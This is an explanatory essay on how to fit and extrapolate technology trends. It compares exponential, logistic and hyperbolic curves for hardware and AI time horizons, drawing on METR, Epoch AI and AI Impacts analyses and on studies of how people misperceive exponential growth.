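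Ordinary confidence intervals can understate the uncertainty in a fitted trend. O'Neill and colleagues fitted 24 quarterly values for the total computing power of installed Nvidia chips and found a doubling time of 9.8 months, with a confidence interval of 9.5 to 10.1 months and an R² of 1.00. But each total includes most of the chips in the previous one, so the 24 values are not independent. The growth rate must therefore be more uncertain than this interval indicates, and future totals are more uncertain still.

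Farmer and Lafond tested their model by making forecasts from past dates, using the previous five yearly changes to estimate the drift, and comparing them with later costs. They made 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, for 53 technologies, including chemicals, consumer goods and computer hardware. The errors grew with the length of the forecast roughly as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large. The simple model assumes that each year's shock is independent of the last, but a year of unusually slow progress tends to be followed by another. A model that allows for this correlation matched the size of the errors well. For the two technologies in the table, allowing for it makes the typical ten-year error about a third larger in logarithms.

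The corrected model gives probabilities for specific outcomes, which a fitted line alone does not. Its median forecast was that the logarithm of solar module prices would fall by 1.70 from 2013 to 2030, or about 10% a year, with a standard deviation of about 1.03. This implies about a 5% chance that the 2030 price would be at or above its 2013 level, because such a price would be at least 1.65 standard deviations above the median forecast.

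Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen significantly over the full period. A forecaster in the past could not have known which to drop, so the tests may be too favourable. Even among the remaining technologies, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted in long-range forecasts, although the data there are sparse. The tests also use cost data, so the numerical results don't transfer directly to time horizons or benchmark scores.

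Plotting costs against production instead of time doesn't seem to remove the problem. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* compares forecasts from Moore's law, generalized to mean exponential improvement over time, with forecasts from Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. In most cases the two forecasts were wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount.

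When Farmer and Lafond increased the number of yearly changes behind each forecast from 4 to 16, the errors shrank about as much as they would have if the underlying rate had been constant. This favours using the longest available period for an ordinary technology. It also favours METR's estimate that time horizons have doubled every 196 days since 2019 over its estimate of every 89 days since 2024, but only if the growth rate was the same throughout.

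## Checking whether the trend is exponential at all

A doubling time describes a trend only if it stays constant. METR's estimate falls from 196 days to 89 days when the starting year is 2024 instead of 2019, so either the rate has changed or the recent values are high by chance. If the rate changed once, the newer doubling time may hold for years. If every doubling takes less time than the one before, no single doubling time is right, and a forecast based on one will underestimate progress.

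### Six shapes on a semi-log chart

| Shape | Formula | Doubling time | On a semi-log chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | x = a + bt | Grows | Rises less and less steeply |
| Exponential | x = x0·e^(rt) | Constant | Straight line |
| Logistic | x = K / (1 + e^(−k(t − t0))) | Almost constant at first, then grows without limit | Starts straight, then bends towards a level line at K |
| Hyperbolic | x = A / (t1 − t)^q | Shrinks to zero | Bends upward and becomes vertical at t1 |
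| Double exponential | ln x = a + e^(b + ct) | Shrinks but never reaches zero | Bends upward but never becomes vertical |
| Two exponentials with a break | ln x = a + rt + γ·max(0, t − τ) | Changes once, at τ | Two straight lines that meet at a corner |

Linear growth looks like a slowdown on this chart. A quantity that starts at 10 and gains 10 a year takes one year to double, then two years, then four.

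The logistic curve is the S-shaped curve on ordinary axes. K is its ceiling, and t0 is its inflection point, the date when it rises fastest and has reached exactly half the ceiling. Its log growth rate is

k × (1 − x/K)

which is close to k while x is far below the ceiling, and half of k at the inflection point. A semi-log chart doesn't show an S, because the line only ever bends downward.

### When each doubling is 10% shorter than the last

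Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The doublings last 4, 3.6, 3.24 months and so on. The first n of them take

40 × (1 − 0.9^n) months

so even infinitely many take only 40 months, which is 4 / (1 − 0.9). This is a hyperbolic trend with q = ln 2 / −ln 0.9, or about 6.6. If each doubling took half as long as the one before, q would be 1 and the total would be 8 months.

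| Months | Growth with constant four-month doublings | Growth with doublings 10% shorter each time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8× | 10× |
| 24 | 64× | 415× |
| 36 | 512× | 3.8 million× |
| 40 | 1,024× | Infinite |

After a year the two trends differ by about 30%, far less than the uncertainty of a typical time horizon. After two years they differ by a factor of more than six. A hyperbolic trend must break down before its final date, because no real quantity becomes infinite, but it can still describe the years before it breaks down.

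Some forecasters have applied such models to AI. In the online discussion *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, one of them argues that time horizons could become infinite by a finite date, because AI systems' success rates may come to fall no faster with task length than people's do. The same forecaster says the trend in how steeply AI success rates fall is noisy. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted a model in which the horizon becomes infinite at a finite date to METR's results. The estimated date hardly moved from the one Moss had assumed before looking at the data, so the data contained almost no information about it.

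### Why a high R² proves little

R², the share of the variation that a fitted line accounts for, is a poor test of whether a trend is exponential. The next table shows the results of fitting a straight line to the first two years of the example above, with growth measured in doublings.

| Month | Doublings so far | Fitted line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | −0.45 | +0.45 |
| 6 | 1.54 | 1.71 | −0.16 |
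| 12 | 3.39 | 3.86 | −0.47 |
| 18 | 5.67 | 6.01 | −0.34 |
| 24 | 8.70 | 8.16 | +0.53 |

The line has an R² of 0.98, although the trend will reach infinity sixteen months later.

The pattern of the differences is more informative. They are positive at both ends and negative in the middle, so the true trend bends upward. With a logistic or linear trend, the signs would be reversed. The doubling counts also show the acceleration, rising from 3.4 in the first year to 5.3 in the second.

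Errors in real data make it harder to tell whether a trend is exponential. An error of a factor of two is one doubling, about twice the largest difference in the table. Errors can also persist from one year to the next, as Farmer and Lafond found for technology costs. A run of good years can then look like a bend, and a proper test has to allow for that.

### A century of hardware

In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) tested whether hardware trends are exponential. They used two series each for storage, data transmission and speed of calculation, one measuring performance and the other performance per unit of cost. Five of the six series go back to the nineteenth century. The series include only technologies that set records, from punch cards to optical disks and from mechanical calculators to integrated circuits.

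An ordinary log-linear fit assumes a straight trend and independent errors. Nagy and colleagues found that neither assumption held. They let errors close together in time resemble each other, and replaced the exponential with a more flexible formula:

y(t) = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

As λ approaches zero, this becomes an ordinary exponential. Growth is slower than exponential if λ is positive and hyperbolic if λ is negative. In the hyperbolic case, the doubling time at each moment shrinks by 0.69 × |λ| years per year. In the example where each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, λ is about −0.15. The estimated λ was negative and statistically significant in all six series, so Nagy and colleagues rejected the plain exponential.

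They could not say what should replace it. They also fitted a double exponential and two exponentials with a break, and compared the shapes with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = ln(number of data points) × (number of parameters) − 2 × (log likelihood)

A better fit gives a higher log likelihood, and a lower BIC is better. The first term penalizes additional parameters, because a more flexible curve always fits past data at least as well. With 30 data points, each additional parameter adds 3.4 to the BIC. The broken trend has two more parameters than the plain exponential, which add 6.8. Because the BIC subtracts twice the log likelihood, the broken trend has to raise the log likelihood by more than 3.4 to get a lower BIC.

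The broken trend scored better than the hyperbola in five of the six series, but the differences were too small to rank the shapes. Nagy and colleagues still expected the broken trend to forecast poorly, because if the rate can change once, it can change again. They also quoted the investor Steve Jurvetson's warning that one can tell almost any story by choosing the segments. The hyperbola requires a date at which performance becomes infinite, and the dates were too uncertain to have any practical meaning.

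An appendix offers a possible reason for the different shapes. If an innovation needs many parts, it arrives when the last of them is ready. In the appendix's model, the statistics of these last arrivals can lead to growth that is slower than exponential, exponential or faster than exponential, so the shape of a given trend has to be determined from data.

Later data do not support continued acceleration. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023) added one new graphics card, the AMD RX 7600, to Kurzweil's chart of computing per dollar since 1900 and argued that the whole record still lay on a faster-than-exponential curve. The doubling time on that curve was 0.93 years in 2023 and still shrinking, so performance per dollar would rise about 1,000-fold by 2030, compared with about 10-fold on an exponential trend based on recent GPUs. The post argued that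 recent estimates were slower because each type of hardware follows its own S-curve, and a short series captures only one type as it levels off.

The author drew the curve by eye, and a former chip designer replied with figures that show progress slowing. In those figures, the first hundredfold gain in performance per dollar after 1997 took six years, the next took nine, and the third, which ended with the same RX 7600, took eleven. A hundredfold gain is 6.6 doublings, so the average doubling time rose from 0.9 years to 1.4 and then 1.7. Epoch AI's rate of 1.49× a year for 2023–2025 also corresponds to a doubling time of 1.7 years. That rate would give a 16-fold gain in seven years, while a 1,000-fold gain in the same time requires 2.7× a year. A new type of hardware could still restore the faster pace, but the record since 1997 looks more like a slowdown than a hyperbola.

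### Technologies that left the trend

Even within computing, improvement often stops being exponential. Muehlhauser and Rieber (2014), in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, collected examples in response to Kurzweil's claim that "every aspect" of information technology grows exponentially. (They note that he himself discusses exceptions elsewhere.)

The clock speed of processors stopped growing exponentially in 2004 because of physical limits. The number of transistors per chip kept growing, as manufacturers put several processor cores on each chip. For about twenty years, the capacity of DRAM chips, which are used for main memory, quadrupled with each new generation, or every three years, so it doubled every 1.5 years. From 1998 it doubled every two years, and from 2006 to 2010 it doubled only once. The price of SRAM, a faster kind of memory, fell steeply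 in the 1980s and more slowly afterwards.

The cost per gigabyte of hard drives fell exponentially for about thirty years, until floods in Thailand destroyed several factories in October 2011. The floods raised prices, which then stayed fairly flat in the following years. No curve fitted to earlier prices could have predicted this change. Some companies that had based their own prices on the old trend struggled to keep those prices.

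Whether progress in processors still looked exponential depended on the measure. Muehlhauser and Rieber found that computations per dollar were still growing exponentially when they wrote, but someone looking only at clock speed would have concluded that progress was over.

They also describe a dispute between Kurzweil and Ilkka Tuomi, who questioned whether trends in computing were exponential. Kurzweil replied that if Tuomi were right, the computer he had used in 1967 and the one he had recently bought could not both exist, given the enormous difference in their speed and price. But Tuomi had not claimed that progress was linear or small. Two computers can show how much a technology has improved, but not whether it improved at a constant rate, because every shape in the table above can pass through two points.

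### Fitting rival curves to time horizons

Kwa and colleagues compared three types of curve when they introduced the time horizon. An exponential fitted with an R² of at least 0.96, varying slightly with the data and method, while a straight line and a hyperbola fitted poorly. They did not try a double exponential or a logistic curve, because with only 11 frontier models they expected the extra parameters to fit noise. They also noted that a double exponential can approximate an ordinary one as closely as necessary, and that the early part of a logistic curve looks almost exactly like an exponential.

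A June 2026 paper on time horizons without written reasoning found a smaller difference. Its R² was 0.87 for an exponential, 0.82 for a hyperbola and 0.46 for a straight line. If all three were calculated on the same scale, the straight line leaves about four times as much variation unexplained as the exponential (0.54 versus 0.13), which is good evidence against it. The hyperbola leaves only about 40% more (0.18 versus 0.13), which is weak evidence against it when the data cover only a few AI models.

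Moss tested shapes that differ less from each other. The analysis used the individual task results behind METR's newer horizons and estimated all the models' abilities together, with ability measured on a scale where exponential growth of the horizon is a straight line. Four shapes for ability over time (a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and a saturating curve) predicted held-out results about equally well. Their forecasts were far apart:

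| Ability over time | Horizon reaches one month | Horizon reaches 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

The dates are averages, and the ranges around them are wide. With the straight-line fit, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months.

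Thomas Kwa of METR replied that the data go back to 2019 and that some of these shapes would probably fit the earlier years badly. Moss then added the older models and found that the four shapes still fitted about equally well. But the older models also added a visible kink to the trend that none of the four smooth curves fitted well.

The horizon trend can bend even if the trend in ability doesn't, because of the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes. But other measures of capability also show a change around 2024.

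### The acceleration of 2024

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested for this change on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index based on WeirdML. On these scales, steady progress is a straight line. Epoch AI compared eight shapes by how well they predicted later models, which is a harder test than fitting past ones:

1. Fit each shape to the models released up to a starting date, such as June 2024 for the ECI.
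2. Predict the scores of later models, and record the typical error for the next six months.
3. Add the next model to the data, fit each shape again, and repeat until the data run out.
4. Average the errors, then check whether leaving out any one observation would change which shape is best.

Epoch AI chose the six-month period in advance but also calculated errors for shorter and longer periods. It prepared the data in four ways, partly because a burst of new releases can look like faster progress. The main conclusions were the same each time.

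Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for non-reasoning models, fit the ECI, the time horizon and mathematics best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. A single straight line fit the WeirdML index best. That test gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that developers have not focused on in training. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it might miss a change.

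This is good evidence that the rate changed, at least in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train models on the results. The exact shape of the trend is less certain. Several upward curves predicted nearly as well as the two lines, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. A forecaster in early 2024 also couldn't have known that reasoning models were about to change the rate.

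The test could not have detected a gradual slowdown, because Epoch AI's smooth curves were all either straight or bent upward, and none was logistic. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether AI progress is approaching a ceiling.

### A logistic curve with its inflection in the past

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons, in minutes, for 15 frontier models from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published the paper in February 2026. From this they argued that the data supported an approaching plateau about as well as continued exponential growth.

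They present this as a reply to METR, which they say fitted such a curve and found an inflection far in the future. But the appendix they cite contains no such estimate. In it, Kwa and colleagues explain why they considered it essentially impossible to predict a plateau from data that showed no sign of one.

Ge and colleagues measured fit by mean squared error in minutes, which was 27 for the logistic curve and 340 for METR's exponential. This comparison favors the logistic curve, which was fitted to minutes, while METR fitted its exponential to logarithms. Errors in minutes depend mostly on the latest and longest horizons. The logistic curve also has one more parameter. Ge and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not claim the comparison is fair.

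Their second model tries to explain why growth might look exponential and then stop. It splits the time horizon h into two parts:

h = γ1 × base × (1 + γ2 × reasoning)

A model's ability without reasoning ("base") and the quality of its reasoning ("reasoning") each follow a separate logistic curve over time. The estimated inflection points were 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The reasoning date is exactly a year later than the simple curve's inflection point. On this account, base models improved rapidly until making them larger became prohibitively expensive, after which progress came mainly from better reasoning.

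A theorem in the paper covers the case where k such technologies follow identical logistic curves at equal intervals and their effects multiply together. Before the first inflection, the log growth rate of the product is k times that of a single technology. Each time one technology levels off, the rate falls by about the rate of a single technology, so with three technologies it goes from 3 times that rate to 2, then 1, then 0. A constant growth rate would therefore require new technologies to keep arriving. Ge and colleagues conclude that exponential progress will end without further breakthroughs on the scale of reasoning, and they leave it to others to judge how likely those are.

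Their stated aim was to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own. They call continued exponential growth plausible and say that data alone can't rule out either view. They tested their curves only on the data used to fit them, and they say the assumption that base ability and reasoning multiply is unproven. The version for the machine-learning conference ICML has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but it repeats that aim and also calls for better ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

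### The ceiling that the curve implies

The paper does not state the ceiling of its simple logistic curve, but the inflection point gives an estimate, because the curve is at half its ceiling there. On METR's old tasks, o3 had a horizon of 92 minutes in April 2025 and GPT-5 had one of 137 minutes in August. Interpolating between them gives about 112 minutes on 6 June, the date of the inflection point, so the ceiling is about 225 minutes, or 3.7 hours.

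The reported error also puts an upper limit on the curve's ceiling. A mean squared error of 27.37 over 15 models is a total of 411, so the curve cannot miss any single model by more than the square root of 411, about 20 minutes. The curve was therefore at most at 157 minutes when GPT-5 came out, two months after the inflection. Since the curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection, the ceiling must be below 5.3 hours.

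A curve with a 3.7-hour ceiling also shows how little the early models affected the fit. If the curve reaches half its ceiling on 6 June and passes through GPT-5's value, it puts GPT-4's horizon at about 0.7 minutes in March 2023. METR measured 5.4 minutes, about eight times as long, but the error is less than 5 minutes.

| Model | Added to METR's chart | 50% horizon | Multiple of a 3.7-hour ceiling |
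|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4.8 hours | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours, after correction | 3.2 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | May 2026 | At least 16 hours | At least 4.3 |

METR published the first of these values, for Claude Opus 4.5, about seven weeks before the paper appeared, but the paper's list of models ends just before that model. That value alone was weak evidence against the ceiling, because the lower end of its interval was 110 minutes.

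The other two values come from METR's newer tasks, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same percentage would put it at about 5.8 hours. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon is still twice that, though a factor-of-two error would bring it down to about the ceiling. METR's estimate for that model from private tasks alone, 7.2 hours, is about a quarter above the adjusted ceiling. Claude Mythos Preview exceeds the ceiling much more clearly. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, but even 16 hours is almost three times the adjusted ceiling.

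The simple logistic curve was wrong within months. METR's original trend, a doubling every seven months, was also too slow. Starting from GPT-5's 214 minutes on the new tasks, it gives about 6.5 hours in February 2026, roughly half of what METR measured for Claude Opus 4.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a forecaster who had since joined METR wrote that predictions made in January already seemed much too conservative a month later.

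The two-part model's projections were also too low, because they stayed close to METR's original trend until about July 2026. Its central idea could still be right if gains from reasoning level off at a higher point than Ge and colleagues estimated and nothing replaces them.

### Why early data can't rule out a later plateau

A logistic curve is always lower than the exponential it starts from, by a fraction equal to the share of the ceiling it has reached:

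logistic / exponential = 1 − x/K

| Share of the ceiling reached | Growth rate compared with the start | Logistic compared with the exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 1% lower |
| 10% | 90% | 10% lower |
| 50% | 50% | Half |
| 90% | 10% | A tenth |

If individual measurements can be wrong by a factor of two, a single measurement can't distinguish an exponential from a logistic until the logistic reaches its inflection point. Many measurements together can distinguish them earlier, but only once the growth rate has fallen noticeably. For example, if time horizons follow a logistic with a ceiling of 1,000 hours, a 16-hour horizon is 1.6% of the ceiling, and the growth rate has fallen by only 1.6%, which is far too little to detect.

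METR calls a logistic curve a poor fit because it has seen no evidence of a slowdown. That is a good argument against a nearby ceiling but not against a distant one. METR's stronger argument is that when all the data come from the left side of the curve, small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings, so an estimated ceiling is of little use even if a ceiling exists. For now, METR's series can't show whether the trend is exponential or logistic, because its tasks don't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. A slowdown beyond that point would be as hard to detect as an acceleration.

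Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* uses the failed curve as an example of a common mistake. Every exponential trend eventually levels off, but not necessarily when someone analyses it. For years, forecasters predicted that the growth of solar power was about to level off, and the United Nations repeatedly predicted the same for falling birth rates. The airspeed record, another of the essay's examples, did level off. It rose through several generations of engines and then stalled at about 3,500 km/h, because no one had enough reason to pay for something faster.

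The essay recommends studying the causes of a trend where possible, such as the number of people an epidemic can still infect. For a trend whose causes are unknown, it suggests Lindy's law, the assumption that a process will last about as long again as it already has. In the version that the essay uses, a trend that has lasted T years has a probability of

T / (T + s)

of lasting at least s more. If AI's current trend began in 2019 and has lasted seven years, it has an even chance of lasting another seven, and a 22% chance of ending within two.

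This rule is only a rough starting point, and its result depends heavily on when the trend began. The essay calls the 2019 date somewhat arbitrary. If the relevant trend is the faster one that began with reasoning models in September 2024, it had lasted less than two years when the essay appeared in May 2026. It would then have a more than even chance of ending within the next two years.

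## What linear measures get wrong and logarithmic ones hide

Progress sometimes comes in one sudden step, and how large the step looks depends heavily on whether the scale is linear or logarithmic. AI Impacts looked for such steps in the history of technology to learn how likely they are in AI. It measures each step by how many years the same progress would have taken at the past rate. Measuring in years lets us compare steps in bridge spans, explosives and chess programs, which otherwise have no unit in common.

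AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes the calculation, which amounts to

jump = progress since the last data point / past rate of progress − years since the last data point

In AI Impacts' example, a quantity was 600 units five years ago and had been growing by 2 units a year. A new development raises it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, but five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of at least 100 years large.

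If the past trend was exponential, the calculation uses logarithms. Suppose a series runs 100, 200 and 400 in successive years and then reaches 3,200.

| | Exponential past trend | Linear past trend |
|---|---|---|
| Past rate | 1 doubling a year | 150 a year |
| Last step | 3 doublings | 2,800 |
| Years of progress in the last step | 3 | 18.7 |
| Jump | 2 years | 17.7 years |
| Last value needed for a 10-year jump | 819,200 | 2,050 |
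| Last value needed for a 100-year jump | About 10^33 | 15,550 |

The same four numbers contain a moderate jump if the trend is read as linear and nothing unusual if it is read as exponential. The exponential reading is clearly better here, because the yearly gain had already risen from 100 to 200 before the last step. A year earlier, nobody could have chosen between the two readings, because a value of 400 after 100 and 200 was either exactly on an exponential trend or one year ahead of a linear one.

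Researchers at AI Impacts assume that a trend is linear or exponential unless it is very clearly something else. They usually treat a curve that doesn't bend upward as linear, and lean towards exponential in ambiguous cases. They reconsider the trend at each data point and calculate its rate from the first and last points of the chosen period. If growth seems to have sped up, they start a new trend only after two jumps in a row, so that a single outlier doesn't raise the expected rate.

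If a trend stalls for a century and then makes up all the missing progress at once, subtracting the elapsed years gives a jump of zero, although people at the time would have found the change very sudden.

### A large factor can be a small jump

The size of a jump in years measures how far a step departed from the earlier trend, which can differ greatly from how large the step was. Over about a thousand years, the power of explosives relative to the same weight of TNT rose from around 0.5 to 2. The first nuclear weapons raised it to about 4,500. AI Impacts counts this as a jump of roughly 7,000 years.

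The step from 2 to 4,500 is a factor of 2,250, or 3.35 OOMs. That is about 19 years of progress at the rate of Epoch AI's chip series, 0.173 OOMs a year, but only four years on METR's time horizon, which doubles every 131 days. An AI system that suddenly exceeded the previous time-horizon record by as large a factor as nuclear weapons did would therefore not count as a moderate jump.

This limits what past records can tell us about AI. AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years in either of its two AI trends. In the ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018, the most noticeable departure was a point four years ahead of the trend. In image recognition, AlexNet, a neural network that won a well-known competition in 2012, was not a ten-year jump in the error rate, its logarithm or its inverse. But a technology that improves quickly can change a great deal in a single year without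 jumping ten years ahead of its trend, so it is better to report the factor of improvement alongside the number of years.

### How the count of jumps depends on the curve

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which its researchers last updated substantially in 2020, covers 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology.

| | At least 10 years | At least 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| All jumps | 88 | 39 |
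| Robust jumps | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one jump | 20 | 15 |
| Trends with at least one robust jump | 16 | 12 |

A jump is "robust" if a researcher judged it a clear departure from an established trend. Most of the 88 jumps are not robust, because they occur in series so noisy or sparse that a new point could easily land ten years from anyone's best guess. The 14 robust jumps of a century or more came from ten events, because one event can affect several measures. For instance, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic set records for both passengers and military loads.

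About a third of the trends had a large, robust jump. AI Impacts deliberately chose trends that seemed likely to have one, so the share among technologies in general is probably lower.

The number of jumps also depends on the assumed curve. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* examines the largest warships of Britain's Royal Navy between 1637 and 1876. Cargo capacity had eleven jumps of more than ten years' progress and weight had six if the trend is modeled as linear growth followed by exponential growth, but neither had any if it is modeled as a hyperbola.

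The SS Great Eastern, a civilian liner launched in 1858, shows how much the choice of curve can matter. Her capacity was about six times that of the largest warship. AI Impacts calculates a jump of 416 years on the exponential trend but 11 years on the hyperbola. On the exponential, ships grow by about 0.4% a year, and at that rate a sixfold increase takes about four centuries. The hyperbola reaches infinity in about 1869, so it passes every possible size by then, and no ship launched in 1858 can be more than 11 years ahead of it.

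The hyperbola fits the warships well but predicted later ships poorly, since about forty years passed before a ship exceeded the Great Eastern's length. A curve that removes every jump from past data may just be flexible enough to make any data look expected, so a close fit doesn't necessarily mean the curve is right.

Other evidence also suggests that some jumps come from the choice of curve. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* notes that ten trends looked linear at some dates and exponential at others, and all ten had jumps. Trends that consistently looked linear or consistently looked exponential were about half as likely to have them. The choice of period matters too. Land speed records have no jump of more than ten years against a single linear trend, but four if one divides the record into several linear trends.

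The large robust jumps accounted for 14% of total progress in an average trend, or 16% of logarithmic progress, so the choice of scale makes little difference to this one statistic.

Jumps often accompany changes in the growth rate, which may be the most useful finding for forecasting. Fifteen of the 38 trends changed rate sharply at some point, and in fourteen of those at least one change coincided with a jump. For example, the highest temperature at which any known material superconducts (carries electricity without resistance) had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year. A new material caused a 140-year jump in 1987, and the rate rose to 5.7 degrees a year. AI Impacts cautions that this pattern was a quick observation and needs checking. If it holds, forecasters shouldn't assume that growth will return to its old pace after a jump.

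### Why the bend on a linear chart moves

An exponential with a constant growth rate looks nearly flat for most of a linear chart and then seems to take off. The date of this apparent takeoff depends on where the chart ends.

Suppose the vertical axis runs from zero to the latest value. The curve passes a tenth of the chart's height when the quantity is a tenth of its latest value, which is one tenfold time before the end:

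bend = end date − 2.303 / r

On a linear chart, a quantity that doubles every year reaches 10% of its final height 3.3 years before the end. If the curve seems to bend at that point, a chart that stops in 2010 has its bend in late 2006, and one that stops in 2020 has it in late 2016. A reader who places the bend at 5% of the height will see it a year earlier, but it will still move forward by one year for every year of new data.

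On a linear chart, the point where exponential growth seems to take off depends on where the chart ends. *Intuition and exponential growth* retells the old story of a ruler who promises one grain of rice for the first square of a chessboard, two for the second, four for the third, and so on. On a linear chart of the first 20 squares, the number of grains seems to take off around square 17. On a chart of all 64 squares, square 17 is indistinguishable from zero and the takeoff seems to come around square 61, even though the number doubles at every square.

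If METR's time horizon doubles every 131 days, it grows tenfold in about 14 months. Any linear chart of that trend will therefore appear to show AI taking off in roughly the last 14 months, whenever someone draws it. This isn't evidence that progress has sped up, because a real acceleration would also bend the line on a semi-log chart. Recent values also dominate when a curve is fitted to the horizon in minutes, which is why Ge and colleagues' logistic curve could miss GPT-4's horizon by a factor of about eight with almost no effect on its score.

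### How people extrapolate exponential growth

People usually guess far too low when they extend an exponential series without calculating. *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (Wagenaar and Sagaria, 1975) reported the first well-known experiments on this. In one task, an invented pollution index ran 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years, and participants had to predict its value five years later.

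The index grows by a factor of e (about 2.72) each year, so the correct answer is 22,026. Wagenaar and Sagaria found that, often, about two thirds of participants gave less than a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth to them beforehand did not help.

A simple model described the answers well. As Wagenaar and Timmers summarized it in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, people apply a constant growth factor that is much too low. Their log growth rate is typically less than a fifth of the true one. For the pollution index, a fifth of the true rate means growth of 1.22× a year instead of 2.72×, which after five years gives 403, under 2% of the correct value.

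That answer is close to what a straight line would give. Adding the average past gain of 36 a year produces 329, and adding the latest gain of 93 a year produces 613. This fits Stango and Zinman's definition of exponential growth bias, quoted in *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*: "the pervasive tendency to linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively."

Some people underestimate exponential growth by even more than a linear projection does. Mother Jones (2009) reported an experiment that asked how large an economy would become if it grew 5% a year for 25 years. The correct answer is 3.4 times its original size. Adding 5% of the original size each year gives 2.25 times, which is more than half the correct answer. Yet only 10–15% of participants answered between half and double the correct value, and about 90% guessed too low. Most participants must therefore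 have guessed less than 2.25 times.

In a study from *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, participants guessed the total number of COVID-19 cases on each of five days in March 2020. Their average guesses rose almost in a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7%. Participants were judging recent events and had nothing to calculate, so the bias isn't only a failure at mental arithmetic.

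These experiments compare people's answers with an arithmetic rule rather than with actual outcomes. Someone who expects pollution to level off has a reason to answer less than 22,026, and five data points aren't enough to prove them wrong. The rule's answer also varies slightly with the method. The rounded values of 3 and 148 imply growth of 2.65× a year, which leads to about 19,300. Neither problem comes close to explaining answers more than ten times too low, but the laboratory results don't establish that cautious forecasts of real trends are mistaken.

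### Falling prices are easier to extrapolate

Timmers and Wagenaar found in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977) that participants misperceived falling series considerably less than rising ones, both as numbers and as graphs. A typical falling series ran 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097 and 403, so the best prediction for five years later was 3. When the series were shown as numbers, about a quarter of participants performed as well as the statistical norm.

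Hardware trends can also be stated in either direction, as a falling price or as rising performance per dollar. The experiment supports giving the falling price to readers who will extend the trend by intuition. However, a falling price also makes past progress look stalled, as in the fall from $1,000 to $1.

Errors on rising and falling series are also hard to compare unless one measures them as ratios. Someone who assumes a fifth of the true rate will extend the falling series to 148 instead of 3. Both this answer and the one for the rising series are wrong by a factor of about 55, but the error is 145 units for the falling series and more than 21,000 for the rising one. A linear measure therefore makes the person seem to understand decline much better than growth.

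The unit of the growth rate matters as well. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* describes an experiment in which participants estimated how many infections slowing an epidemic would prevent. The correct answer is the number of cases with fast growth minus the number with slow growth, and participants estimated those two numbers as well. Among those who answered the prevention question first, 66% gave a number smaller than the difference between their own two estimates when growth was stated as a rate, and 76% did when it was stated as a doubling time. So people underestimate the effect of a change in the growth rate by more than their errors about growth would imply.

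Doubling times nevertheless reduced the overall bias. Asking about time gained instead of cases avoided helped most, and the typical participant then answered correctly. This is a good reason to state the difference between two technology trends in months or years. "The faster trend reaches this level eight months earlier" is probably easier to grasp than the ratio between two future values.

### Miles per gallon and dollars per task

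In *The MPG Illusion*, Larrick and Soll (2008) found a different mistake with inverse measures that affects decisions even without extrapolation. The United States measures fuel economy in miles per gallon, which has the same form as computing per dollar. In one experiment, a town that wanted to save as much fuel as possible could replace its 15-mpg cars with 19-mpg cars, or an equal number of 34-mpg cars with 44-mpg cars. All the cars covered the same distance.

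| | From 15 to 19 | From 34 to 44 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in miles per gallon | 4 | 10 |
| Gain in OOMs | 0.103 | 0.112 |
| Gallons saved per car over 10,000 miles | 140 | 67 |

About a quarter of the participants chose the first option when they saw miles per gallon, but nearly two thirds chose it when they saw gallons per 100 miles. The second option looks much better in miles per gallon, although it saves less than half as much fuel as the first.

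Taking logarithms doesn't correct this mistake, because the second option has a slightly larger ratio and so is also slightly ahead in OOMs. The fuel used over a fixed distance is proportional to gallons per mile, so the right measure is the plain difference in gallons per mile.

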